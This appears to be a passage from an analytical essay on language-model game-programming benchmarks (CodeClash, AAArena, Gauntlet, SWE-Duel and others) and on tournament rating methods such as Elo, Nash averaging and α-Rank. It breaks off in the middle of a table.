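Yang and colleagues released the first version of CodeClash in November 2025. They tested eight models in six games: Core War, Halite, Robocode, poker, Battlesnake, and RobotRumble, in which two teams of robots fight on a grid. Every pair of models played ten tournaments of 15 rounds in each game, 1,680 tournaments in total.

Each model starts with a simple working bot, the game's documentation and a copy of the game for test matches. In each round it can issue up to 30 commands, for example to read a file, change the bot or run a test. It has no memory of earlier rounds except what it has written to files. The instructions suggest analysing the match records and testing new versions, but give no advice on how to win any particular game.

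Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with an overall Elo rating of 1389, ahead of GPT-5 with 1360 and o3 with 1343. Qwen3 Coder came last with 952. The order varied a lot between games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led in three of the six games but came fourth in poker. GPT-5 led in poker and Robocode, and o3 led in Halite.

CodeClash's website still listed the same eight models in March 2026, so these ratings cover models from 2025. In a newer contest, LLM Skirmish, models write JavaScript programs that play a real-time strategy game, and Claude Opus 4.5 leads with 85 wins and 15 losses. Neither ranking shows whether a model adapted, because a model that writes the better program in the first round can win a tournament without revising that program.

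### What the models did after losing

Yang and colleagues tested whether models adapt after a loss by measuring how often they won the next round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all its rounds, but less than a third of those immediately after a loss. o3 won 65% of all its rounds and 26% of those after a loss. After five losses in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won less than 15% of the time, and every other model won less than 10%. The researchers conclude that models struggle to reconsider a strategy that has failed.

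Low win rates after a loss are weaker evidence of a failure to adapt than they appear, because a loss is also a sign that the model is in a tournament it was likely to lose anyway. Suppose a model has a 91% chance of winning each round in three quarters of its tournaments and an 11% chance in the rest, whatever happened in earlier rounds. It then wins 71% of its rounds overall, 30% of those after one loss, and 11% of those after five losses in a row. These figures are close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's, although the imaginary model gets neither better nor worse after a loss. In CodeClash tournaments, one side did often win nearly every round. The low recovery rates do show that the losing side rarely caught up, but the loser may have improved without winning more, because its opponent was revising its program too.

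The researchers therefore also examined how the models worked by having GPT-5 review what each model did in a round and answer three questions. On a sample of 100 cases, GPT-5's answers matched the majority view of three human reviewers 88% to 94% of the time, depending on the question.

- *Did anything the model had seen justify its changes?* For every model except the two Claude models, the answer was no in more than 65% of rounds. Many models read only the first lines of a match record, or just calculated their win rate.
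- *Did the model give an unsupported reason for a loss?* Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 17% of rounds overall and in 46% of Battlesnake rounds. Typically, a model explained a defeat after reading a part of the record that did not include the deciding moment.
- *Did the model test its changes?* Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in 56% of rounds and GPT-5 in 50%, but o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in only about 20%.

Many of the changes were therefore rewriting in the sense above, but this did not always hurt a model's results much. In almost 80% of rounds, o3 had no evidence to justify its changes, and it seldom tested them. It still finished 120 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4, which usually had evidence for its changes. The quality of the first program may have mattered more than the later changes.

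The models' programs also became more varied over time. Yang and colleagues compared the ten Battlesnake programs that a model wrote in ten tournaments against the same opponent. On a scale where identical texts score 1, GPT-5's programs had an average similarity of 0.41 in the first round and 0.16 in the last. Yang and colleagues see this as a sign of creativity, but ten copies of a program would also drift apart if a model edited each at random. Different code can also play much the same way, as Kumar and colleagues found with their evolved Core War programs. The growing variety is therefore compatible with both adapting and rewriting.

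The models never reused much of what they wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 files per tournament and did not touch 18 of them after the round in which it made them. Many were near-copies of one analysis script for different rounds. Because these files were the model's only memory, the clutter may have made earlier lessons harder to find. However, o3 created fewer than five files per tournament and did almost as well.

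### Tournaments with six players

Results are harder to learn from when more than two players compete. Yang and colleagues ran 20 Core War tournaments in which programs from six models shared the memory. The winner changed from one round to the next 48.4% of the time, compared with 18.2% in duels. Some increase is inevitable, because a winner drawn at random would change 83% of the time with six players and 50% with two. But six-player results were less predictable even relative to these random rates, since the winner changed 58% as often as a random one would (36% in duels).

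The winner of a six-player tournament took 28.6% of the points on average, compared with 78.0% in duels. A model may fall from first to third because it made its program worse, because another player started attacking it, or because it was unlucky. The overall ranking of the six models was still almost the same as in duels, and only two adjacent models swapped places.

### Separating the first draft from later improvement

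A model may win a tournament because it wrote a better first draft of its program or because it made better revisions. *CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) scores the two separately. Models write programs for chess, bridge, Texas hold'em and gomoku (five in a row), and have up to four rounds to work on them. After each round, every model receives the full match records, the ranking and the code that all the other models wrote.

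Fu and colleagues then test every version of every program against all the others, including versions from later rounds, much like the master tournaments used to study arms races. From these results they calculate two scores:

- The *base score* is the average win rate of a model's first program against the other models' first programs.
- The *improvement score* is the slope of a straight line fitted to the model's results over the rounds, where each version's result is its average win rate against all other versions.

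Suppose a model's four versions win 40%, 46%, 49% and 57% of their matches. A line fitted to these win rates rises by 5.4 percentage points per round. All four versions face practically the same opponents, so the rise cannot come from opponents getting weaker.

Fu and colleagues find that models with good first drafts don't always improve the most, and that some models with a poor start overtake others. So revising a program seems to be partly a separate skill from writing the first draft. But the improvement score doesn't isolate what a model learns from its own matches. All the code is public after the first round, so a model with a weak program can also improve by copying the leader's.

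A program that fails to run also distorts the score. Fu and colleagues reduce this distortion by fitting a line to the results instead of subtracting the first from the last, but with only four rounds, the reduction is limited. If the second version in the example failed to run and scored 0%, the slope would rise from 5.4 to 10 points per round, although the final program would be no better.

### The CodeClash ladder

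When all the models keep revising their programs, a model can improve and still lose more often. Fixed opponents avoid this problem, but they have to be of a suitable strength. In *OptiArena*, models improve game programs that are then scored against hidden reference opponents. Neither a program that flips as many discs as possible nor a competent one that searches many moves ahead wins a game against the Othello reference opponent, so a win rate against that opponent would not show the progress from the first program to the second.

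A ladder solves this by starting with weak opponents. In a later version of their paper, Yang and colleagues built one for Core War, with 264 programs written by people, and one for RobotRumble, with 58. In each game, they played all the programs against each other and numbered them from weakest to strongest. A model starts with the code of the weakest program and plays seven rounds against each opponent, revising its code between rounds. To move up, it has to win the last round and a minimum number of the seven. The paper gives this minimum as a majority in the main text but as three in the appendix. The climb ends at the first opponent the model fails to pass.

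The table shows the highest-ranked opponent each model beat in its best run out of five, and the model's rating from the tournaments between models.

| Model | Core War ladder (of 264) | Core War rating | RobotRumble ladder (of 58) | RobotRumble rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 260 | 926 | 57 | 1092 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 233 | 1043 | 54 | 1044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 205 | 1641 | 43 | 1423 |
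| GPT-5 | 201 | 1199 | 51 | 1293 |

The ladder ranks these four models in almost the reverse of their tournament order, although Yang and colleagues call the two rankings broadly consistent. GPT-5 mini had the lowest Core War rating of all eight models in the tournaments, but it stopped four places from the top of the ladder.

The two tests may reward different things. In a tournament, a model builds on a very simple bot and faces a rival that changes. On the ladder, it starts with a human-written program and can fit its code to one unchanging opponent at a time. Counting only the best of five runs also favours a model whose results vary widely, but chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When the researchers gave three of the models different editing tools, four of the six scores stayed the same and the others changed by one or two places, so particular opponents seem to stop particular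 models.

GPT-5 mini reached its ladder score of 260 with code it had just adjusted to beat the opponent at that rank. The same code might lose to programs lower down, so the score doesn't mean its program is the 260th best.

Even so, the ladder results qualify the best-known result from 2025. *But we code to achieve goals*, the announcement of CodeClash, reported that in one game even the worst program on the human leaderboard was far ahead of the best model. Yang and colleagues still write in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, that top models lose every round against expert human programmers. That finding comes from a single game and a single opponent. On the ladders, models of the same generation passed most of the human-written programs, although they had the advantage of starting from human code and none reached the top.

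### AAArena's archive of human programs

Newer models have reached the top of similar rankings. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them in AAArena, a benchmark based on an annual programming competition at Tsinghua University. The benchmark has 12 games from past competitions and 1,920 programs that contestants wrote for them. There were fewer contestants than programs because some submitted several versions.

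A model receives the rules, the ranking and the code of the program ranked 40th. It can test its program against 128 opponents of its choice and study detailed replays of those matches. It can also have up to 16 versions evaluated against the entire archive, which gives each version a rating, a rank and a result against every opponent. There is no limit on thinking time or the number of edits.

Claude Opus 5.5 came first in six of the 12 games. GPT-6 Sol and GLM-5.3 came first in four each, and the other models in one to three. No other model ranked higher than Opus 5.5 in any game. The table shows Opus 5.5's rank in each game, with games ordered by the number of human-written programs. The size of the rules is the number of elements in a formal description of them.

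| Game | Human programs | Size of the rules | Rank of Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 44 | 1,127 | 1 |
| Rollman | 64 | 1,539 | 1 |
| LostSpace | 111 | 2,297 | 1 |
| MoneCraft | 112 | 1,823 | 1 |
| AntWar | 114 | 2,160 | 5 |
| SnakeGo | 141 | 1,538 | 1 |
| AquaWar | 170 | 2,531 | 1 |
| AntWar2 | 191 | 6,368 | 5 |
| Generals | 197 | 2,683 | 10 |
| LOTA | 200 | 4,513 | 15 |
| Miracle | 253 | 4,391 | 6 |
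| Dorado | 323 | 4,241 | 2 |

Yang, Liu and colleagues point out that models did worse in games with longer rules. But the six games with the shortest rules also had the fewest human programs. The best human program was probably stronger in games where more people submitted one, so the results cannot separate the effect of longer rules from that of stronger human programs.

The score for each run is the highest rating from any of its evaluations. This makes sense in a competition, where an author would also keep the best version, but it inflates the score. Suppose a model submits 16 equally strong versions, and luck shifts each rating with a standard deviation of 30 points. The highest rating will be about 53 points too high on average. A run also ends as soon as the model reaches first place, so one lucky evaluation can be enough to put it there. The researchers report the median of three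 runs, which protects against one exceptional run but not against this bias, because every run has it.

In some games, Opus 5.5's lead over the best human program is too large for luck to explain. In Pacman it reached a rating of 2704, while other models' results imply that the best human program is rated at most 2236. In Rollman it reached 1010, compared with at most 534 for the best human program. But in MoneCraft its lead is between 28 and 99 points, and choosing the best of several evaluations could account for much or all of that.

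Each evaluation also shows the model which opponents its program lost to, and the next evaluation uses the same opponents. A program can therefore improve its rating by adjusting to those particular opponents, and running more matches per evaluation would not remove this bias. Yang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not measure performance against unseen opponents. Performance could drop substantially against such opponents, as it did for ShinkaEvolve's boat programs. First place in AAArena also depends on ratings, so a program can reach it without beating the best human program in a direct match.

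### Evidence that feedback helps

AAArena includes a direct test of whether models use what happens in their matches. GLM-5.3 played three of the games under two conditions, one with full replays of its test matches and one in which it learned only whether it had won. In both, it also received the evaluations against the whole archive. It finished 1st in Pacman with replays and 11th without them, 9th and 22nd in AntWar, and 15th and 23rd in Miracle. If the model were rewriting its program without using what happened in the matches, replays should make no difference.

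All three results agree in direction, but individual runs vary a great deal. Two Pacman runs with apparently identical settings reached ratings of 2097 and 2704, a larger difference than the one between runs with and without replays. In another test, practising only against the four strongest programs gave worse results in all three games than choosing opponents at random. This fits the earlier finding that a program that always loses gives its author little useful information.

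In one run of Dorado, a game about mining gold and recruiting heroes, GLM-5.3 first corrected an error in its program, which had been counting dead miners as if they still occupied a mine. It then made the program keep track of when each mine was open, and by the tenth evaluation the program had reached 14th place. Concentrating upgrades on two heroes raised it to 3rd. Switching to a team of four heroes dropped it to 46th, and using one ability more recklessly dropped it to 43rd. The model went back to its best version each time and finally reached 2nd. AAArena keeps only the best result, so setbacks like these do not affect the score.

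### Games against built-in opponents

Many commercial games come with computer players at several levels of difficulty, which can serve as fixed opponents. *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) uses them in a benchmark called Gauntlet. A model receives a description of a game, a way to send commands to it and an empty file for its program. It works in a single session and decides when to stop. The researchers save every version of the program, then test the saved versions on maps and random starting conditions that the model has never had access to.

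The three main tasks are StarCraft II, an open-source version of Civilization, and an unpublished *roguelike*, a game in which the player explores dangerous levels that change with each playthrough. The table shows the average success of the finished programs. Claude Opus 4.8 is the predecessor of Claude Fable 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol is the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra. In StarCraft II, Elite is a high difficulty level, and Cheater: Insane is the highest, where the computer player has unfair advantages.

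| Task | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roguelike | 39% | 85% | 86% | 98% |
| StarCraft II, Elite | 0% | 59% | – | 92% |
| StarCraft II, Cheater: Insane | – | 0% | – | 69% |
| Civilization, one normal opponent | – | 5% | – | 100% |

The newer models won at levels where earlier ones had won nothing or almost nothing. Outside the roguelike, each GPT-6 Astra average comes from only three sessions, and at the highest StarCraft II level the model won 16, 5 and 12 of the 16 games in each session. Comparisons between models from different companies are less certain than those within one company, because each model used its own company's coding tool.

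Huang and Xiao also tested how much the models gained from interacting with the roguelike. Models that wrote a program in one attempt averaged at most 27% success, and giving them a detailed specification of the game changed little. Access to the game itself raised success by 10 to 78 percentage points, depending on the model. Part of this gain may come from learning how the game works rather than from studying defeats, but models now write much better programs when they can try them out.

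The programs still tended to suit the level a model had developed them for. GPT-6 Astra's programs for Elite opponents won at most one of six games against Cheater: Insane. The best program it developed against Cheater: Insane won 59 of 60 games across all ten levels. Programs evolved against a single opponent over-specialise in a similar way, but here the program developed against the hardest opponent also did well against the easier ones. In Civilization, GPT-6 Astra's programs won every game under the conditions they were made for and 74% of the decided games under seven others. They did worst when there was a second opponent.

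### Which failures of 2025 remain

The CodeClash models often made up reasons for their losses. Gauntlet's records contain much better diagnoses. In one StarCraft II session, the model's program won, but only just before the time limit. The model replayed the game with extra measurements and found that the program kept no record of enemy buildings and its army was wandering instead of searching for them. The model added a systematic search of the map, which cut the time needed by 67%, and the finished program won 14 of 16 games.

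In a Civilization session, five groups of settlers disappeared soon after a city produced them. The model attributed the losses to enemy attacks and twice tried sending escorts, without success. It then found a message in the game's records showing that the settlers had disbanded for lack of food. It abandoned its first explanation, changed the rule for producing settlers, and confirmed the fix by replaying the same game. In the two Civilization sessions that Huang and Xiao read in full, the model revised or rejected its explanation in 26% of its investigations.

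These cases show that newer models can find the cause of a defeat. Yang and colleagues counted unsupported claims, but Huang and Xiao did not, so it is unclear how often the newer models still invent a cause. A correct diagnosis also doesn't guarantee a good program. The program from the settler session won only 2 of its 16 games.

Testing has improved less. The newer models test often while they work, but they tend to reuse the same cases. In 65 of 91 roguelike sessions that the model chose to end, its final check included no new starting conditions. In Civilization, where one game can take hours, Fable 5 ran a median of 1.5 new full-length tests of its finished program, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran a median of zero. Of the models' 21 final claims about how well a program would do, 18 were higher than its score in the hidden test.

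Huang and Xiao tried to improve this in the roguelike. They paused a session and continued it in two otherwise identical copies, one with the old test cases and the other with new ones of the same kind. With Fable 5, the new cases led to a better program in all nine pairs that finished, by an average of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 20.1). Three more pairs did not finish, so the true gain could be somewhat smaller.

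The same change did not clearly help two other models. Most of Opus 5's programs were already clearing all 80 hidden games when the researchers paused them, which left almost no room to improve. Sonnet 5's programs were weak, and in several sessions it never used the test cases it was given. New test cases therefore seem to help a model that has room to improve and runs the tests.

Long periods without progress also remain common. In the roguelike, the strongest models reached 90% of their final score within the first 25% to 40% of a session. One GPT-5.6 Sol session in Civilization ran for about 190 hours and tried some 300 versions, but its final program won none of its 16 games. The final programs from two other sessions with the same model and settings won 12 and 16. In AAArena, Yang, Liu and colleagues tripled the number of matches and evaluations for GLM-5.3 in four games where it had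 not come first. Its best program did not improve in two of them, and rose from 26th to 19th and from 9th to 6th in the others.

It is unclear whether the newer models would also recover better from losses against a rival that keeps changing. AAArena's archived programs and Gauntlet's built-in players stay the same while a model revises its code, so a weakness the model finds in one round is still there in the next. In CodeClash, the opponent also revises its code and could have fixed the weakness by the next round.

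## What ratings from a tournament measure

CodeClash and AAArena both reduce thousands of matches to one rating per contestant. This rating describes how a contestant did against the opponents it met. Using it to predict results against other opponents assumes that a single number can capture a contestant's strength and that the pool resembles those other opponents. Either assumption can be false without the ranking showing it.

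### Fitting ratings to results

Arpad Elo's original system adjusts both players' ratings after every match:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected score)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K is usually 16 or 32. Suppose K is 32 and a bot leads its opponent by 100 points, so its expected score is 64%. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.36 = 11.5 points, and if it loses, it drops 20.5. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction.

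These updates give more weight to recent matches, which makes sense for people, whose skill changes. A finished bot stays the same, so organisers can use all its results at once. They usually fit the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each player i a strength βᵢ and assumes that

chance that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

This is the Elo formula on a different scale, where one unit of strength equals 174 Elo points. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Balduzzi and colleagues show that strengths do this exactly when each player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

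Suppose each pair of the three Core War bots plays 100 matches. The bomber wins 73 against the scanner and 40 against the replicator, for a total of 113. The scanner wins 100 in total and the replicator 87. The best-fitting Elo ratings put the bomber 30 points above the scanner and the scanner 30 above the replicator. These ratings predict that the bomber will win 54 matches against the scanner and 59 against the replicator. The total of 113 is right, but each prediction is off by about 19 wins. Only the totals affect the fit, so a pool without any cycle could produce the same ratings.

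### Adding a copy of one bot

The averages of log-odds used earlier to measure strength are a quick approximation to this fit. They put the bomber first with 0.2, the scanner second with 0 and the replicator last with −0.2. Copying the scanner raised the bomber's average earlier, and an exact copy of the replicator even changes the order:

- Scanner: (−1.0 + 0 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.25
- Bomber: (0 + 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.4) / 4 = 0.05
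- Each replicator: (0.4 − 1.0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = −0.15

The scanner now leads. In a full Bradley-Terry fit, the bomber goes from 30 Elo points ahead of the scanner to 35 behind. Doubling the original replicator's matches against the other two bots would have the same effect as adding the copy, because the fit weights every match equally.

Exact copies are easy to remove, but a pool of language models may contain several versions from one family that play much alike, and someone has to decide which to keep. An author could also enter extra bots that lose to their main bot. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that such distortions can mislead training methods that use Elo ratings to decide which players to develop.

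### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a rating method that ignores copies:

1. Convert the table of win rates to log-odds.
2. Treat the table as a zero-sum game in which two players each choose a mix of bots, and calculate the equilibrium mix. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
3. Rate each bot by its average log-odds against that mix.

For the three Core War bots, the mix is about 42% bomber, 17% scanner and 42% replicator. All three score 0 against it, so they tie. Adding the second replicator splits the replicator's 42% between the two copies, and all four bots still score 0. A tie is a reasonable result for a cycle, although it hides which bot beats which. In a transitive game, the best bot gets all the weight, and the other bots' ratings depend only on how they do against it.

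The calculation is fast for two-player zero-sum games, but it requires a result for every pairing. The ratings can also depend on which equilibrium the organiser picks. For example, the fourth Core War bot from earlier wins 60% of its matches against the bomber and the replicator and half against the scanner. Always choosing this bot is an equilibrium, and the bomber scores −0.4 against it. The most even equilibrium is 71% fourth bot and 29% scanner. The bomber scores 0 against that mix because its wins against the scanner make up for its losses to the fourth bot. It therefore ties for first place with the fourth bot, which usually beats it.

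Small errors in the data can change the scores a lot. If the bomber and the replicator play only 20 matches, the bomber has a 13% chance of winning more than half of them, although its true win rate is 40%. The table would then show the bomber beating both other bots, so Nash averaging would put all its weight on the bomber, and the scanner's score would drop from 0 to −1.0. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium can jump in this way.

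Balduzzi and colleagues also applied the method to 20 players of 54 Atari video games, treating the games as opponents. The human player tied for first with the best programs, so they suggest that the programs' apparent superiority came from the choice of games. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that such ratings may rest on a few tasks even when there is plenty of data, and that users cannot give important tasks more weight.

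Balduzzi and colleagues propose *multidimensional Elo* for predicting individual matches. It adds numbers to each player's rating to describe cycles. With two extra numbers per player, it correctly predicted the favourite in all three pairings of the Go cycle that ordinary Elo got wrong. It does not solve the problem of copies.

### α-Rank

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, rate bots by how long each would dominate an evolving population. For a two-player game in which both sides choose from the same bots, the model works as follows:

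1. All m members of a population use the same bot.
2. One member switches to another bot, drawn at random.
3. Members copy each other, favouring the bot with the higher payoff, until everyone uses the same bot again.
4. The process repeats, and a bot's score is the share of time for which the whole population uses it.

The chance that the new bot takes over is

(1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−mαd))

where d is its payoff against the old bot minus the old bot's payoff against it. If d is 0, the chance is 1/m. The number α controls how strongly members favour higher payoffs. With win rates as payoffs, d is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for a replicator among bombers. If α is 10 and the population has 50 members, a single replicator then takes over 86% of the time, and a single bomber almost never takes over a population of replicators.

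The ranking uses a large α, so a winning bot nearly always takes over. Each of the three Core War bots then dominates a third of the time. Adding a copy of the replicator affects α-Rank's results, with the scanner now dominating 40% of the time and the other three bots 20% each. Two of the three possible newcomers now beat the bomber, but only one beats the scanner, so a population of bombers lasts half as long on average as a population of scanners.

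Omidshafiei and colleagues designed α-Rank mainly for games with more than two players or with payoffs that are not zero-sum. Such games can have many equilibria, and finding even one may take too long. α-Rank always gives a single answer, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of possible line-ups. But that number can be huge. A game with six roles and ten bots for each has a million line-ups, and the transition table described in *α^α-Rank* (2019) has a row and a column for each line-up.

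*OpenSpiel* (2019), a paper on a software library for games research, lists the handling of cycles as an advantage of α-Rank over Elo. Both methods rank rock, paper and scissors equally, but α-Rank also shows which strategy displaces which. Noise is still a problem when α is large. A bot that wins 51% of its matches then takes over almost as surely as one that wins 99%, so an error in a measured win rate near 50% can reverse the result.

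### Voting rules and full tables

Another approach treats each bot as a voter that ranks all the bots by how well they do against it. The bomber ranks the replicator first, itself second and the scanner last. In the *Borda count*, a bot earns one point from each voter for every bot ranked below it and half a point for every tie. All three Core War bots earn 3 points. Adding the second replicator, which is both a candidate and a voter, gives the scanner 8 points, each replicator 6 and the bomber 4.

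Rankings can combine games with different scoring systems, but they discard the size of each lead. Some voting rules ignore copies of a candidate. One of them, *maximal lotteries*, draws the winner at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other candidate would be preferred on average. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that Nash averaging is a rediscovery of this rule that extends it to other kinds of payoff. It also notes that later extensions to games with many players may lose the protection against copies.

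Organisers can also publish the full table of win rates and let readers find the pairing they care about. Adding a copy of a player leaves the existing entries unchanged. The drawbacks are that even 39 players have 741 pairings, each of which needs enough matches to be reliable, and that readers must decide for themselves which player is best.

| Method | Three bots | After copying the replicator |
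|---|---|---|
| Average log-odds | Bomber 0.20, scanner 0, replicator −0.20 | Scanner 0.25, bomber 0.05, replicators −0.15 |
| Nash averaging | All 0 | All 0 |
| α-Rank with a large α | All 33% | Scanner 40%, others 20% |
| Borda count | All 3 | Scanner 8, replicators 6, bomber 4 |

### SWE-Duel

Recent contests between language models mostly use Bradley-Terry ratings. Minn, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Duel*, had models set each other problems in real software projects. The models do not write bots for these contests, but their results form the same kind of table. A problem goes through four steps:

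1. The setter adds a feature to a project and writes tests for it.
2. In a new session, the setter hides a bug that those tests miss, and writes a secret test that catches it.
3. In another new session, the same model has to fix the bug without being told that there is one. This screens out unsolvable problems.
4. The opponent reviews the code under the same conditions. It wins the turn if its version passes every test, including the secret one, and otherwise the setter wins.

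Each entrant was a model combined with a *harness*, the software through which the model edits files and runs commands. Eleven entrants played 50 matches of 30 turns each. If the entrant setting a problem failed five times to produce a valid one, its opponent automatically won the turn, which happened in 281 of the 1,500 turns.

Minn and colleagues calculated ratings in several ways. Their main ranking counts each match as one result, won by the side that won more turns. Other versions count each turn as a separate result, and either include or exclude the automatic wins.

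| Entrant | Rank by matches | Rank by all turns | Rank by turns, no automatic wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Codex CLI | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with mini-swe-agent | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 with mini-swe-agent | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| MiniMax M3 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Nemotron 3 Ultra's rank changes the most because it produced only 7 of the 15 problems it was supposed to set. It places third if those failures are ignored and ninth if they count against it. Minn and colleagues count them in their main ranking because they regard setting problems as part of the skill. The third-place result is also unreliable, since nine of Nemotron's ten wins as a setter came from one problem.

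Rating entrants by turns instead of matches also changes the size of the gaps between them. The ratings imply that GPT-5.5 with Codex CLI has a 99% chance of beating Claude Opus 4.8 with the Claude Code harness in a match, but only a 57% chance in a turn. Even the main ranking is uncertain, because no two neighbouring entrants are distinguishable at the 95% level and the leader could plausibly rank anywhere from first to fifth.

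An entrant's success also depended on its opponents. Kimi K2.7 Code won 17.9% of its contested turns as a setter, but when Minn and colleagues gave all the problems to one fixed solver, it solved all 13 of Kimi's. They conclude that Kimi had exploited weaknesses of particular opponents. This is plausible, but 13 problems is a small sample. Even if each problem had a 17.9% chance of defeating the solver, the solver would have an 8% chance of solving them all.

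Gemini 3.1 Pro joined after the other ten had finished. It played only five of them, chosen by a rule that favors informative pairings, and came last with one draw and four losses. Adding it did not change the order of the others. Skipping the other five matches saved about $136 of an estimated $379. But this was an easy case, because a player that loses to almost everyone belongs near the bottom whichever opponents it meets. In a game with cycles, five matches could rank a newcomer wrongly. For example, a new bomber that happened to meet mostly scanners would look much stronger than one that met mostly replicators.

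### Ratings across ten games

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rates 39 models that play ten games, including chess, poker and a bargaining game. The models choose each move themselves instead of writing a program to play. The paper fits one Bradley-Terry model to all the results and gives each game the same total weight, so that a game with many matches does not dominate the ratings.

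A scheduler saves matches by pairing two models less often once confidence about which is stronger exceeds 95%. This cut the number of matches from 384,200 to 147,015 and the cost from about $3.8 million to $1.4 million. Plomecka and colleagues tested the scheduler on an earlier chess tournament in which all 18 models had played each other 40 times. Using 24% of those games, it always found the same top five as the full tournament. Its ratings were no more accurate than those from the same number of games spread evenly over all pairings.

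Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest rating, with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361, Claude Fable 5.2 with 356 and GPT-6 Astra with 313. These four stay on top when the researchers leave out any one game, and under six of the seven methods they tried for combining the games. The order is much less certain lower down. Only 11 of the 38 pairs of neighbours in the ranking are clearly distinguishable.

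Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a single strength per model and that the ratings depend on the pool. Both limits are visible in their data. When the pool grew from 23 to 39 models, GPT-5.5's rating fell by 27 points and o3's rose by 13, although neither model had changed. GPT-5.5's expected score against o3, based on the ratings, therefore fell from 71% to 66%. The ranking was more stable, with only 2 of the 105 pairs of unchanged models swapping places.

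The choice of matches has a similar effect. In a simulation, the researchers removed one model at a time and let the scheduler rate it again as a newcomer. The three best models were rated 61 to 71 points too low, because the scheduler soon stopped giving them weak opponents and mostly matched them with models of similar rating. One number can't describe a model perfectly when its strength differs from game to game, so its overall rating depends on which opponents it plays most.

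Two models with similar overall ratings can perform very differently against each other in individual games. In the first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were rated only 4 points apart. In four board games, Opus 5 won 54 matches against Sol, drew 1 and lost 13, but it lost all eight of their chess games and lost at poker by 118 matches to 82. When choosing a model for one of these games, the results from that game are more useful than the overall rating.

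### Cycles among language models

Neither Minn and colleagues nor Plomecka and colleagues measure how common cycles are among language models. In a separate SWE-Duel experiment, each of the same three models competed against itself using different harnesses. Claude Code beat Codex CLI by 46 turns to 44, Codex CLI beat mini-swe-agent by 46 to 44, and mini-swe-agent beat Claude Code by 49 to 41. Minn and colleagues find that chance could explain all three margins in this apparent cycle.

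Apparent cycles are common even when no real ones exist. If three equally strong players play each other and no match can end in a draw, their results will form a cycle by chance one time in four. A fair count would compare the number of cycles in a results table with the number expected by chance. The 39 models in Plomecka and colleagues' data form 9,139 groups of three, so the data could support such a test for each game. The cycles among Kumar and colleagues' evolved warriors were between programs in one game, and may not carry over to the models themselves.

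### When an Elo table is good enough

A plain Elo table is enough to show which contestants are generally stronger in a pool like the one tested, provided its ratings fit the results of individual pairings. The ratings for the three Core War bots don't. They predict that the bomber will win 59% of its matches against the replicator, but it wins 40%. Over 100 matches, chance usually shifts a win rate by about 5 percentage points, so it is unlikely to explain a 19-point gap.

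The ranking should also hold under reasonable changes to the pool, such as removing near-copies or one group of opponents, and the gaps between ratings should be larger than the uncertainty. The top four in Plomecka and colleagues' ranking pass a similar test for games. The gaps between most models in the middle of their table are too small, so a reader should treat those models as roughly equal.

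Elo ratings are a poor guide to how exploitable a program is, even when they fit the game results well. Suppose KataGo plays the same number of games against each of 99 ordinary Go programs and the adversary that captures its rings. If it wins every game against the 99 and loses every game against the adversary, it still wins 99% of its games, and no other program in the pool can have a higher rating.

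## Testing a system against its copies and successors

A developer who needs a strong opponent for a new system can often use a second copy of the system or its previous version. These opponents take little effort to set up and are usually close to the new system in strength, but matches against them support fewer conclusions than one might expect.

### Playing against a copy

In a symmetric zero-sum game, the expected payoff of bot a against an exact copy satisfies u(a, a) = −u(a, a), so the payoff is 0 and the bot's expected score is 50%. If one side has an advantage, such as the first move in Go, the copies still average 50% once they swap sides. The best chess program and a program that moves at random would both average 50% against their own copies, so the score contains no information about skill.

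Matches between copies can help measure how much the first move is worth and how far luck can shift a result. Luck plays a larger part when language models write the bots, because two copies of the same model write different programs. One copy may win 12 of the 15 rounds in a tournament, even though each would average 50% over many tournaments. If this happens often, a model's 12 wins against a rival model are weak evidence that it writes better bots.

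Copies also share blind spots, so they can fail to exploit each other's mistakes, as KataGo's copies did with rings of stones. SWE-Duel builds in this weakness by requiring a model to be able to fix the bugs it plants. Minn and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the difficulty of each problem to its author's own ability to find bugs. If a model plants a bug that its copies cannot find, the bug never reaches an opponent, even if a different model would have found it at once.

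In games that are not zero-sum, a strategy's score against a copy of itself shows how it would do in a population of its own kind, but not how it would do against others. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two bots that always defect earn much less than two that play tit for tat.

### A chain of four versions

A new version that beats the old one may be stronger against all opponents, or it may only be good at countering its predecessor. A single win is consistent with either explanation, and so is a series of such wins.

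Suppose a system has had four versions, and each after the first won 65% of its matches against the one before. A 65% win rate corresponds to a lead of 107.5 Elo points, so adding the three leads puts the fourth version 323 points above the first, with a predicted win rate of 86.5% against it. But those two versions have never played each other, and the three known results are compatible with any win rate between them. The table shows three possibilities that fit the known results equally well.

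| | Only strength | One third strength, two thirds countering | Only countering |
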